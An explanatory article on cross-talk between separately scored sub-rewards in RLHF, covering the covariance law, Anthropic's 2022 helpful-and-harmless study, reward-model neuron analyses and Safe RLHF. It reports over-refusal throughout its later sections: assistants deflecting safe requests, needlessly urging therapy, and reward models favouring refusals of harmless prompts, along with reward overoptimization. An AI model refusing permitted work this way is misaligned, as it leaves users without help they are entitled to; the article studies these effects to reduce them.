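# Cross-talk between sub-rewards: when scoring parts of a value separately gives separate control

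## What it means to split a value into separately scored parts

A sub-reward is a score for one named part of a larger objective, and it forms part of the signal that trains an AI model. The larger objective is usually broad, such as "a good answer" from a language model. Developers split it in the hope that the parts, such as helpfulness and harmlessness or the individual lines of a grading rubric, are easier to judge than the whole. If a model is accurate but long-winded, giving brevity more weight quite often changes the accuracy of its answers as well as their length, even though separate scores seem to offer separate control. Cross-talk, a telephone engineering term for one line leaking into another, here means a change in one scored part caused by optimizing or scoring a different part.

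How far the dials work separately depends on what training does with the scores.

### How a language model learns from a reward

For any prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response. In reinforcement learning, the model is called a policy, and training on a reward makes high-scoring responses more likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic recipe. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect human judgments about which of two responses to the same prompt is better, and fit a reward model to those judgments. Finally, the policy writes responses, the reward model scores each one as a whole, and an algorithm uses the scores to adjust the policy.

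A reward model is usually a language model with a small addition. As the network processes a prompt and a response, it produces a hidden state, a long list of numbers that encodes the text. A small linear layer, the reward head, multiplies those numbers by learned coefficients and adds them up into one score. Training fits the scores to the judges' choices through the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a judge prefers response 1 to response 2 is

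$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(r(y_1) - r(y_2)\big),$$

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Only the difference between two scores counts, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. The scores have no natural zero, and how widely they spread depends on how consistently the judges' choices separated good responses from bad ones. That becomes awkward once a developer wants to add the outputs of two reward models together.

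To score several sub-rewards, a developer can train separate reward models or attach separate heads to one shared network. Some sub-rewards don't require a learned model because a program can compute them, for example by comparing a final answer with a reference or counting words.

Any of these scores is a stand-in for the thing the developer wants. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) separates the proxy reward, which the algorithm can compute, from an unknown "ground truth" reward, and the hope is that raising one will raise the other. Push the proxy too far and the true quality gets worse, which is overoptimization. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

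$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. KL(q‖p) is the average of log(q/p) over responses drawn from q, where log(q/p) measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more likely a response is under q than under p. The divergence is zero when the distributions are the same and grows as they move apart. A large β keeps the policy close to its starting point. Lambert describes much of the research on this kind of training as a question of how to use a "KL budget", and sub-rewards have to share that budget.

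### Adding the parts up

The algorithm maximizes a single number, so somebody has to turn the list of sub-rewards into one. This step is scalarization. *DVAO* (2026), a paper on training with several rewards, gives the usual practice as a convex combination, meaning a weighted sum whose weights are non-negative and add up to one:

$$s = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_n r_n.$$

A sum of this kind, with one function per attribute, correctly represents an agent's utility exactly when the attributes are additively independent. This condition comes from multi-attribute utility theory, whose standard text Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa published in 1976. *Graphical models for preference and utility* (Bacchus and Grove, 2013) defines it through gambles. Attributes are additively independent if the agent is indifferent between any two gambles that give each attribute, taken singly, the same odds,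 even if good values of one attribute tend to occur with good values of another in only one of the gambles.

In their counterexample, an agent assigns utility 5 to being healthy and wealthy, 2 to being healthy only, 1 to being wealthy only and 0 to being neither. One gamble makes all four states equally likely and has an expected utility of 2. Another gives an even chance of having both or neither and has an expected utility of 2.5. The probability of health is one half in both gambles, as is the probability of wealth, so no sum of a health score and a wealth score can reproduce the agent's preference for the second. Asking about each attribute on its own would not have exposed the problem, because the agent prefers health whether rich or poor, and wealth whether well or ill. *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences*, the paper that introduced this weaker property,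 derives more general formulas for utility that include the sum as a special case.

Answers to questions can easily fail the test in the same way. Suppose a medical answer is valuable if it is both accurate and complete, and almost worthless if it lacks either quality. A policy that gives answers with both qualities half the time and neither the other half is then much better than one whose answers always have exactly one. But the two policies get the same average score if accuracy and completeness are scored separately and added with equal weights.

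Additive independence is a property of the developer's values, though, and doesn't affect what a policy can do. Even if those values are additive, accuracy and brevity may be tied together in every answer the model can write. This correlation between parts, which an additive value ignores, determines how training changes the policy.

### Testing the dials

In the strict sense, independent control means that changing one weight changes its own part and no others. A developer can test for this with a cross-effect table, which has a row for each weight and a column for each measured part. The developer first trains a baseline policy. Then, for each weight, they raise it while holding the others fixed, train again from the same start, and measure the change in every part. The diagonal entries show whether each weight affects its own part as intended, and the rest show cross-talk. If control is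 independent, the off-diagonal entries are no larger than the differences between repeated runs.

If the weights must add up to one, raising one means lowering another, so the table mixes the effect of weighting brevity more with the effect of weighting accuracy less.

Researchers often have a goal other than separate control. *MO-GRPO* (2025) describes a common goal of multi-objective reinforcement learning as approximating a set of Pareto-optimal solutions that covers many trade-offs. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no part can improve without another getting worse, and the set of such outcomes is the Pareto front. To trace a front, a developer trains policies under many weightings and plots the results. A long, smooth front is useful because it lets the developer choose how much accuracy to give up for how much brevity. But every move along it that improves one part makes another worse.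 If each part could reach its best value without affecting the others, the front would shrink to a single point. A wide front is therefore evidence both that the weights have an effect and that the parts are competing.

### The covariance law

Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, derive a formula for what one small training step does to each part. Fix a prompt, and let p(y) be the probability that the current policy gives to response y. The step replaces p with the distribution q that maximizes

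$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[s(y)] - \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p).$$

The KL term here measures distance from the current policy, whereas the penalty in ordinary training measures distance from the starting model. The KL term keeps the step short. Without it, the best q would put all its probability on the top-scoring response. The step size is η, and a small η penalizes any movement heavily.

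A Lagrange multiplier for the requirement that probabilities add up to one gives the solution:

$$p^+(y) = \frac{p(y)\,e^{\eta s(y)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\big[e^{\eta s(y)}\big].$$

Each response gains or loses probability according to its score. For small η, the exponential is close to 1 + ηs(y) and Z is close to 1 + ηs̄, where s̄ is the average score under the current policy. Hence

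$$p^+(y) \approx p(y)\,\big[1 + \eta\,(s(y) - \bar s)\big].$$

Responses with above-average scores become more likely, in proportion to how far above average they are. To find the change in part m, multiply by its score and sum over responses. The term without η is the old average of part m, and what remains is

$$\Delta r_m \approx \eta \sum_y p(y)\, r_m(y)\,(s(y)-\bar s) = \eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_m, s).$$

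The covariance of two scores is positive when they tend to rise and fall together and negative when one tends to rise as the other falls. For a full training set, the change is the average of these covariances over prompts. When s is a weighted sum, the covariance splits up:

$$\Delta r_m \approx \eta \sum_j w_j\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_m, r_j).$$

The change in part m depends on its own weight, through its variance, and on every other weight, through its covariance with the part that weight applies to. These covariances are on-policy, meaning they are computed across the responses that the current policy gives to the same prompt. Raising weight j by one unit adds η·Cov(r_m, r_j) to the change in part m, so for a single small step the cross-effect table is the covariance matrix times η. This local table is symmetric, so raising the accuracy weight by one unit adds the same amount to the change in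 brevity as raising the brevity weight by one unit adds to the change in accuracy.

### Four answers, worked through

The numbers that follow are an illustration and come from no experiment. A policy gives four equally likely answers to a question. Their accuracy scores are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and their brevity scores are 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9, so the correct answers are the long ones. Both averages are 0.5. The variance of accuracy is 0.25, the variance of brevity 0.10, and the covariance −0.15. The formula then gives the change in each part per unit of step size:

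| Weight on accuracy | Weight on brevity | Change in accuracy | Change in brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +0.25 | −0.15 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.15 | +0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.05 | −0.025 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | +0.01 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | −0.03 | +0.025 |

The rows with a single non-zero weight make up the local cross-effect table. Independent control in the strict sense fails here because rewarding either part alone lowers the other. With equal weights, accuracy rises and brevity falls, although the developer is rewarding both. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, accuracy falls and brevity rises.

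With an accuracy weight of 0.4 and a brevity weight of 0.6, accuracy rises and brevity doesn't change, because the brevity weight is just large enough to offset the loss of brevity that the accuracy weight causes. The developer therefore still has a weaker kind of control, and can change one part alone by setting both weights in the right ratio. Both parts improve when the accuracy weight is between 0.375 and 0.4 and the rest goes to brevity, but that range is narrow and hard to find by guessing.

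Such a ratio exists whenever the covariance matrix Σ is invertible. If d is the list of changes the developer wants, the weights Σ⁻¹d produce those changes to first order. Σ is not invertible only if some part, or some weighted combination of the parts, has the same score on every answer. This happens, for example, when two scores are perfectly correlated, and then no choice of weights can change one without changing the other.

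Moving accuracy alone is slower, gaining 0.01 per unit step against 0.25 for training on accuracy only. Some of that factor of 25 is an artefact of scale, since the weighted scores nearly cancel and the policy hardly moves. It is fairer to compare the two policies after they have moved the same KL distance. For a small step, that distance is about η²/2 times the variance of s, and the variance is 0.25 for accuracy alone and 0.004 for the 0.4 and 0.6 mixture. At equal distance, the isolated gain in accuracy is about 32 percent of the unrestricted one. In general the fraction is √(1−ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the two parts (about −0.95 here); at a correlation of 0.99 it would be 14 percent. Real algorithms must also estimate the small remainder from a limited sample of answers, which makes the estimate noisy.

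When two parts are positively correlated and both weights are positive, raising one part always raises the other. If the second score had rewarded length instead of brevity, the covariance would have been +0.15, and holding length constant would have required a negative weight on that score. Many recipes don't allow negative weights. In the set-up of *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026), for instance, the user supplies strictly positive weights.

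### How far the law reaches

The law is local because it drops terms of order η², while training consists of hundreds or thousands of steps, each from a new policy. Ordinary algorithms also update network parameters that all prompts share, instead of solving for p⁺ prompt by prompt. Many clip each update, discarding the part that would change probabilities too much. Lu and Jiang prove that the guarantee of improvement still holds with clipping if the discarded part is small enough, but their training experiments also included declines that the sign of the covariance did not indicate.

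Covariances shift as the policy does. In the smallest case that Lu and Jiang work through, the policy chooses between two responses, one of them better for part m, and gives the worse one probability p. The covariance of part m with the total is then

$$p(1-p)\,(r_{\text{good}}-r_{\text{bad}})\,(s_{\text{good}}-s_{\text{bad}}).$$

If the total favors the response that scores worse on part m, the covariance is negative, and part m falls at every step until the policy gives almost nothing but that response. As this happens, p(1−p) shrinks toward zero, so the covariance is small by the time part m has fallen most of the way. With more than two responses, the covariance can change sign during training. For the four answers above, weights of 0.4 and 0.6 isolate accuracy only while the answers are equally likely, and after a few steps a different ratio is needed.

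A correlation across a dataset also differs from the quantity in the law. Easy questions tend to get short, correct answers, and hard ones get long answers that are often wrong. Brevity and accuracy may therefore correlate positively over the whole dataset, even though the longer answers to any single hard question are more often right. Training compares answers to the same prompt, so the correlation within each prompt determines the update. A dataset may also contain responses from other models, which respond differently from the policy being trained. A low correlation between two parts' scores in a preference dataset is thus weak evidence that a developer can control those parts separately.

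### Where cross-talk arises

Cross-talk can enter at four places: the labels, the scoring model, the combination rule and the policy. They call for different repairs.

Human or AI judges supply the labels, and a judge who dislikes an answer for one reason may mark it down on everything, which psychologists call the halo effect. For example, an answer with a false statement can get a low mark for completeness even if it covers every point. A reward model that fits such labels perfectly will reproduce this bias. Correlated labels don't prove a halo effect, because accurate answers may really be more complete. Testing for one requires deliberately varying one quality and checking whether the marks for the other change.

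The scoring model can add its own leak when several heads read the same hidden state. For a hidden state h and two heads with coefficient vectors v₁ and v₂, the covariance of the scores is v₁ᵀCov(h)v₂. The scores can be strongly correlated even when v₁ and v₂ are orthogonal, because the features in h vary together across responses. During training, correcting one score also changes the features the other heads use. Separate networks avoid this sharing but take more compute, and they still learn any leak present in their training labels.

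The rule for combining sub-rewards can reverse an outcome. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used algorithm, the policy writes a group of responses to each prompt. The algorithm adds up each response's weighted sub-rewards, then subtracts the group's average total and divides by the group's standard deviation. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on converting symbolic music into programs, points out that because this normalization comes after the sum, sub-rewards with high variance can dominate, whatever weights the developer intended. That happened with the four answers, where equal weights favored accuracy because its scores were more spread out. The method in *GDPO* (2026) normalizes each sub-reward within the group before adding them. For the four answers, equal weights under this method correspond to raw weights of about 0.39 for accuracy and 0.61 for brevity, which lie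 inside the narrow band where both parts rise. With the same answers, scores and nominal weights, brevity therefore falls under GRPO's rule and rises under GDPO's.

Normalizing each part puts them all on a common scale but doesn't change how they correlate. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* points out that positively correlated rewards still raise each other's covariance with the total. A developer who adds three overlapping measures of thoroughness and one of brevity in effect counts thoroughness three times.

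Finally, cross-talk can come from the policy, even if the labels are clean, each score has its own network and the rule treats every part alike. The kind of training step Lu and Jiang analyze only reweights responses the policy already gives, so a response with probability zero stays at zero. None of the four answers in the example was both correct and very short. If we add a fifth, equally likely answer with accuracy 1 and brevity 0.9, the covariance between accuracy and brevity shrinks from −0.15 to −0.088. Equal weights then raise accuracy by 0.076 and brevity by 0.009 per unit step, whereas before they lowered brevity. The rewards are the same, so the difference comes from the responses available to the policy. Consistent with this, Lu and Jiang trained several models on the same rewards by the same procedure and found that the parts interfered in some models and improved together in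 others.

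## One preference model for helpfulness and harmlessness: Anthropic, 2022

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, is an early, detailed record of cross-talk between helpfulness and harmlessness. The team collected separate human judgments for the two aims and used them to train a chat assistant. Both sets of judgments went into one preference model, their name for a reward model, which gave each response a single score instead of one for each aim. The model therefore learned the trade-off between the aims by itself. The developers could influence that trade-off only through the amount of each kind of data, its weight in training, and the prompts on which the policy later practiced.

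### How the workers compared replies

Crowdworkers chatted with a model, usually one with 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). At every turn they chose between two replies, and the conversation continued from the one they chose. On the helpfulness task, workers asked for advice or for help with writing and other text tasks, and chose the more helpful and honest reply. On the harmlessness task, they red-teamed the model (attacked it to find its weaknesses) by trying to get it to use abusive language or assist with a crime, and chose the *more harmful* reply. The preference model then learned to score that reply lower.

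Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, give two reasons for this design. Showing two replies gives attackers twice as many chances to catch harmful behavior, and each choice yields a labeled pair for training. The team had at first asked for the least harmful reply. But Bai and colleagues found that workers who were trying to provoke bad behavior sometimes got confused when they also had to pick good behavior, and this often led to errors in the data.

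Helpfulness conversations tended to improve as they went on because each continued from the better reply, while red-team conversations continued from the worse reply and deteriorated. As a result, the harmlessness data contained many examples of what to avoid but few of how to handle a harmful request well.

The judgments were also noisy. The team left "helpful" and "harmless" undefined and relied on the workers' intuitions, and Anthropic's own researchers agreed with the workers on only about 63% of comparisons. When Ganguli and colleagues had reviewers rate the success of 1,000 attacks, agreement was 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

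The main experiments used about 96,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons. No comparison had both labels, so the data can't show how the two qualities covary across replies to the same prompt.

### Worse than guessing

Bai and colleagues trained preference models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, to see how helpfulness and harmlessness interacted in the scoring. They held the number of comparisons at 42,000 and varied the harmlessness share from zero to 100% in steps of ten points. Models trained on only one of the two aims did far worse than chance (50%) at picking the better reply in comparisons for the other.

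A model that had learned nothing about harm would score near 50%. A model that scores far below that is ranking replies backwards, so some feature that marks the better reply in one dataset must mark the worse reply in the other. That feature is probably whether the reply does what the user asked. But the two datasets contain different requests, so the result doesn't show that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict on any single request. A scorer that can tell an attack from an ordinary question can rank replies correctly in both datasets. Bai and colleagues suggest that preference models trained on a mixture do roughly this, first classifying the data and then scoring accordingly.

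Larger models were better at it, and their accuracy depended less on the mixture. A second experiment kept the data fixed and multiplied the harmlessness part of the training loss by a weight λ. Raising λ from 1 to 10 lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in the smallest model and by 1.5% in the largest. This drop is an off-diagonal entry in a cross-effect table, measured on the preference model instead of the policy.

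A small calculation, with invented numbers, shows how that could happen. Suppose a preference model can't distinguish between the requests in some group, and that a fraction q of them are attacks. For the attacks, workers always rank refusing above answering, and for the rest they always rank answering above refusing. If d is the score of a refusal minus the score of an answer, training minimizes

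$$-\lambda q \log\sigma(d) - (1-q)\log\sigma(-d),$$

and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\sigma(d) = \frac{\lambda q}{\lambda q + 1 - q}.$$

Refusing outscores answering whenever q is above 1/(1+λ), which is one half when λ is 1 and one eleventh when λ is 10. Suppose a small model treats alike a group of requests of which 20% are attacks. Raising λ from 1 to 10 then makes refusal the higher-scoring reply to all of them, including the 80% that are innocent. A larger model might sort the same requests into one group with 1% attacks and another with 99%, in which case raising λ would not change the higher-scoring reply for either group. On this account, the cross-talk comes from a failure to tell requests apart, and the weight only determines whether the mistakes reduce helpfulness or harmlessness.

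Bai and colleagues also trained preference models on a mixture of the two kinds of chat data and human comparisons of text summaries. The large models did as well on both chat and summaries as specialized ones, so sharing a network was not enough to cause interference.

### How refusal spread to ordinary requests

Anthropic then trained policies on the preference model's score. Many of the policies trained earlier in the project gave exaggerated replies to anything remotely sensitive, and recommended therapy or other professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Refusing or deflecting a safe request is called over-refusal. Here it was cross-talk, because training for harmlessness had made the policies less helpful on safe requests.

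Bai and colleagues attribute this to harmlessness being easier to learn than helpfulness. On a red-teaming prompt, the policy only has to recognize that a request looks harmful, and a reply such as "I can't answer that" is probably enough for a very good score. Being helpful requires solving whatever problem the user has brought, which takes much longer to learn. A policy rewarded for both therefore improves quickly at harmlessness and slowly at helpfulness.

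The score distributions fit this explanation. During training, a 52-billion-parameter policy's harmlessness score climbed into the upper tail of the preference model's scores for the human-labeled harmlessness data, where there were few examples to keep the scoring accurate. Its helpfulness score stayed well within the range of scores for the helpfulness data. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimized harmlessness while helpfulness was probably still under-optimized. The KL penalty did little to restrain the policy because its coefficient was only 0.001, and the team thought the penalty might be unnecessary.

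More red-teaming data of the same kind wouldn't have helped much. If refusal is the least harmful reply available, a policy quickly learns to refuse and then has nothing left to improve. Bai and colleagues wanted what they called a "hostage negotiator", an assistant that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps tries to talk the user out of it. Their labels gave almost no guidance toward this behavior, because beyond the first turn of a conversation the data didn't show what a sophisticated reply to a harmful request looks like.

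Evasion also appeared without any policy training. Ganguli and colleagues tested rejection sampling, in which a model writes 16 replies and the system keeps the two that the preference model scores as least harmful. These systems were the hardest to attack, but the researchers judged that they tended to be harmless by being evasive. So the original model already produced some evasive replies, and the preference model ranked them near the top. Reinforcement learning only had to make them more frequent, as the covariance law would predict.

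Anthropic's partial fix was to use a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning. This changed the mix of requests the policy trained on but not the preference model. The new mix seems to have caused cross-talk of its own. In the final training run, the team checked whether the policy assigned more probability to the better reply in held-out comparisons. It did not seem to improve on the harmlessness comparisons, and the team suspected that the large share of helpfulness prompts was the reason.

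The model trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness was much harder to provoke into harmful replies than one trained for helpfulness alone, but workers who judged only helpfulness still preferred the helpfulness-only model. On less adversarial requests, however, there was no sign that harmlessness training had made the assistant less useful. Anthropic hired professional writers to produce examples of good conversations with an assistant, most of them not very adversarial. When the models answered the same prompts, workers preferred the replies of the model trained for both to the writers' replies 56% of the time, and preferred the helpfulness-only model's replies to the writers' 51% of the time.

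### Inside 54 small reward models

Anthropic released the comparisons as a public dataset, usually called HH-RLHF, and other researchers have trained hundreds of models on it. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, used it to look for the conflict inside the network. They trained six small language models, three sizes each of GPT-2 and SmolLM2, as reward models on helpfulness data, harmlessness data or both. Three random seeds per combination gave 54 reward models. They tested these on 17 helpfulness tasks and eight harmlessness tasks from three public benchmarks.

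Over-refusal was already present in the scores, before any policy existed. One test, XSTest, includes dangerous requests, for which a refusal should score higher, and safe requests with alarming words in them, for which an answer should. These are the average accuracies:

| Training data | Refusal should win | Answer should win |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness only | 98.7% | 5.8% |
| Helpfulness only | 11.5% | 91.4% |
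| Both | 86.1% | 63.9% |

The specialized models apply nearly the same rule to dangerous and safe requests. The mixed models distinguish between them, but still score a refusal above an answer for more than a third of the safe requests.

Tanwar and Atanasova measure the loss by behavioral retention, which is the share of test items the mixed model gets right out of those that at least one of the two specialized models gets right. Retention averaged 0.57 on helpfulness tasks and 0.62 on harmlessness tasks. It was high for ordinary instruction-following (up to 0.96) and for refusing offensive requests (0.87), but fell to about 0.24 on some adversarial tests, where the worse answer looks better on the surface.

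The averages exaggerate the damage, because the two specialists often err in opposite directions, so at least one of them is right on most items. On one adversarial test, the helpfulness-only models scored 23%, the mixed models 21% and the harmlessness-only models 74%. The mixed models had lost almost nothing of what helpfulness training taught, yet their retention was 0.24. Tanwar and Atanasova read the 74% as evidence that harmlessness training makes a scorer robust to superficial appeal. It could also reflect a reversed preference, which would score well on a test designed to penalize the usual preference. The same models scored only 16% on a standard test of instruction-following, which fits that explanation.

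Accuracy on held-out HH-RLHF comparisons is a more direct measure. In the next table, the specialists' figure is the simple average of the helpfulness-only model's accuracy on helpfulness data and the harmlessness-only model's accuracy on harmlessness data. The gap is in percentage points.

| Base model | Specialists | Mixed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, 135 million parameters | 70.5% | 64.4% | 6.1 |
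| SmolLM2, 360 million | 72.5% | 68.5% | 4.0 |
| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion | 74.1% | 73.2% | 1.0 |
| GPT-2 small | 69.7% | 64.9% | 4.8 |
| GPT-2 medium | 71.7% | 68.2% | 3.5 |
| GPT-2 large | 70.6% | 64.7% | 5.9 |

### The neurons that both aims use

To find which neurons serve each aim, Tanwar and Atanasova ranked neurons by their average activation on one kind of data, selected the top 10%, and ablated them by setting their activations to zero. Ablating the harmlessness neurons in the harmlessness-only models lowered accuracy on harmlessness tasks by about 12 points. Ablating the helpfulness neurons in the helpfulness-only models lowered accuracy on helpfulness tasks by about 7 points and raised it on harmlessness tasks by about 5. They conclude that neurons for one aim often suppress the other.

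That gain could also come from ablation damaging the scorer. On safe XSTest requests, the harmlessness-only models rose from 6% to 33% after ablation, and on dangerous ones they fell from 99% to 71%. The helpfulness-only models fell from 91% to 70% on safe requests and rose from 12% to 27% on dangerous ones. All four figures moved toward 50%, where a damaged scorer would end up. Tanwar and Atanasova also report that ablation shrank the scores toward zero. Their comparison with randomly chosen neurons shows that the selected ones matter more than most, but a rise from far below chance is weak evidence that these neurons had been suppressing anything.

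The evidence from overlap is better. About half of the neurons important for either aim were important for both, compared with 30% for random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer. In the mixed models, ablating the shared neurons lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 points on helpfulness tasks, while ablating the neurons specific to one aim never lowered it by more than 1.2 points. An overlap of one half implies that the shared group is about twice the size of either specific group, which is too small a difference to explain its larger effect on accuracy.

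Sharing neurons would do no harm if both aims needed the same information. To test this, Tanwar and Atanasova used activation patching, which copies the activations of chosen neurons from one network into another as it processes the same text. They patched the mixed model's shared neurons with activations from the helpfulness-only model, and separately with activations from the harmlessness-only model. A task scored +1 if both patches moved accuracy in the same direction, −1 if they moved it in opposite directions, and 0 if neither had an effect. On harmlessness tasks, which involve decisions about refusing, the average was −0.50, compared with +0.375 for random neurons, so the two kinds of training had given the same neurons conflicting roles. On helpfulness tasks, which involve judgments of ordinary quality, the average was −0.04, compared with +0.09 for random neurons, so there was hardly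 any conflict.

### Whether the finding holds for large models

The largest model in the neuron study has 1.7 billion parameters, about a thirtieth as many as Anthropic's largest in 2022. Bai and colleagues warned that studying only small models could lead to wrong conclusions. In their experiments, training for helpfulness and harmlessness reduced general ability in models below roughly 10 billion parameters but improved it somewhat in their 13- and 52-billion-parameter models.

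The SmolLM2 results follow the same trend, with the penalty for mixing falling from 6 points to 1 as the models grow. GPT-2 doesn't follow it, but the large GPT-2 is unusual because its mixed versions varied widely between seeds and ablation barely affected it. The average gap also hides weaker results on hard cases. The mixed 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2 ranked refusals first for 98% of dangerous XSTest requests, but ranked answers first for only 68% of safe ones. With scale, the penalty seems to disappear from typical comparisons sooner than from borderline requests, where over-refusal occurs.

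Shared neurons with conflicting roles do occur in somewhat larger models. *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma with about 7 billion parameters, all of them policies rather than reward models. The researchers compared each model's activations before and after safety training, and found that patching in the activations of about 5% of its neurons restored 90% of the effect on safety. The key neurons for safety overlapped substantially with those for helpfulness, but not with those for reasoning. Giving the shared neurons their activations from helpfulness training made the models less safe, and using the activations from safety training made them less helpful.

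This makes it unlikely that the overlap is a quirk of very small reward models. But 7 billion parameters is below the size at which Bai and colleagues saw the general loss in performance disappear. Chen and colleagues also did their safety training on the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF, so a conflict caused by the labels would also appear in the neurons they studied.

### Conflict in the values and conflict in the labels

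Some of the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness comes from the values themselves. If a user asks for a plan to rob a bank, a helpful reply is harmful because it helps, and better labels won't change that. Bai and colleagues expected this tension to remain, with caution reducing performance somewhat at the margin.

The therapy replies don't fit that description, because sending a mildly annoyed user to a therapist makes the reply less useful and prevents no harm. Bai and colleagues attributed part of the tension to their own data collection. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, an outside audit of the labels, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) read about 4,200 conversations that had been labelled the more harmless of a pair. In 11.8% of them, the model had declined for safety reasons or explained the problem. In 44.5%, it was harmless only because it had failed to perform, for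 instance by repeating the question or producing nonsense. The remaining 43.7% were harmful but were chosen because the alternative was worse.

These labels may be correct, since nonsense may well be better than abuse and a comparison records only which of two replies is better. But the dataset lacks enough pairs in which a thoughtful refusal beats an empty one. Without them, the preference model has little basis for scoring the thoughtful refusal higher, and the policy gets no extra reward for producing it.

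The choice of prompts added to the problem. Some workers had counted questions about alphabet soup as red-teaming. Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" were more common in the harmlessness prompts than in the helpfulness prompts, so a model that can't judge requests well could treat the words themselves as signs of danger. Chehbouni and colleagues trained three older language models on the data and found that exaggerated caution differed between demographic groups. Making a model harmless doesn't require this harm, which comes from the sample of prompts. The researchers also surveyed the 100 most influential papers that cite the dataset and found that some of its limitations had come to be presented as an inevitable trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness.

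None of these studies measures how much of the conflict would remain with better labels. Bai and colleagues proposed an experiment in which workers choose the best reply to a harmful request instead of the worst. An explained refusal would then rank above both compliance and a bare "I can't answer that", so harmlessness training would reward the more helpful refusal. Later projects changed other parts of the design. Safe RLHF used separate models for helpfulness and harm, and Constitutional AI replaced the human harmlessness labels with an AI's judgments based on written principles.

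## Separate helpfulness and harm models joined by a constraint

In Anthropic's 2022 data, no comparison had both a helpfulness and a harmlessness label, and one model scored replies for both. For *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), workers at a Peking University project ranked the same replies once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and a separate model learned from each set of rankings. Training then made replies as helpful as possible while keeping their average harm below a limit. The experiments used small models that are now long out of date, but *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still treats this objective as the standard form of constrained training on human feedback.

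### Two rankings of the same replies

The labeling scheme came from a sister project, described in *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023). Workers checked each question and answer against 14 categories of harm and marked the pair safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked several answers to the same question for helpfulness and for harmlessness, with the safety marks visible. Accurate instructions for making methamphetamine would rank high on helpfulness and low on harmlessness. Every safe answer had to rank above every unsafe one on harmlessness.

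Dai and colleagues report that workers agreed with each other more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately (69% and 67% of the time) than when they gave a single overall preference (62%).

Dai and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model, which gives more harmful replies higher scores, on the harmlessness rankings. Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero, so a limit on them would be arbitrary. To set a zero, they also used the safety marks, treating each one as a comparison with an imaginary reply on the border between safe and unsafe. That reply has a cost of zero, so unsafe replies should score above zero and safe ones below it.

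### The limit and the multiplier

Ideally, no reply would ever have a cost above zero. As *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) points out, that requirement covers every possible response, which makes the problem hard to solve with neural networks. Dai and colleagues limited the average cost instead:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}[R(y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(y)] \le -d.$$

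Here θ stands for the policy's parameters, R is the helpfulness reward, C is the cost and d is a safety margin. The averages run over the training prompts and the policy's replies to them. A Lagrange multiplier λ turns the limit into a penalty of adjustable size:

$$\max_\theta \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; \mathbb{E}[R(y)] - \lambda\big(\mathbb{E}[C(y)] + d\big).$$

Training alternates between the policy and the multiplier. While λ stays fixed, the policy trains on R − λC, which is an ordinary weighted sum. The algorithm then compares a moving average of recent costs, C̄, with the limit and adjusts λ:

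$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha \lambda_k (\bar C_k + d).$$

λ grows when the average cost is above the limit, so harm counts for more in the next policy update, and shrinks when the average cost is below it. In the second round of training, λ started at 0.5, the learning rate α was 0.04 and the limit was −3. An average cost of −1 would have raised λ to about 0.52 in one update.

When this process settles, λ is positive only if the limit constrains the policy, which is then exactly at the limit. If the policy has room to spare, λ is zero. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) derives this condition for agents working under several budgets.

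### Three rounds of training

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a version of Meta's LLaMA model trained to follow instructions, and produced three successors, Beaver-v1, v2 and v3. In each round they collected new replies, had workers rank them, trained new reward and cost models, and ran the constrained training. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the latest model to find prompts that still produced harmful replies.

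Human reviewers judged 53.08% of Alpaca's replies to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. In human comparisons, Beaver-v3 gained 364 Elo points over Alpaca for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, those gains correspond to winning about 89% and 80% of direct comparisons. With GPT-4 as the judge, the gains were 245 points for helpfulness and 268 for harmlessness.

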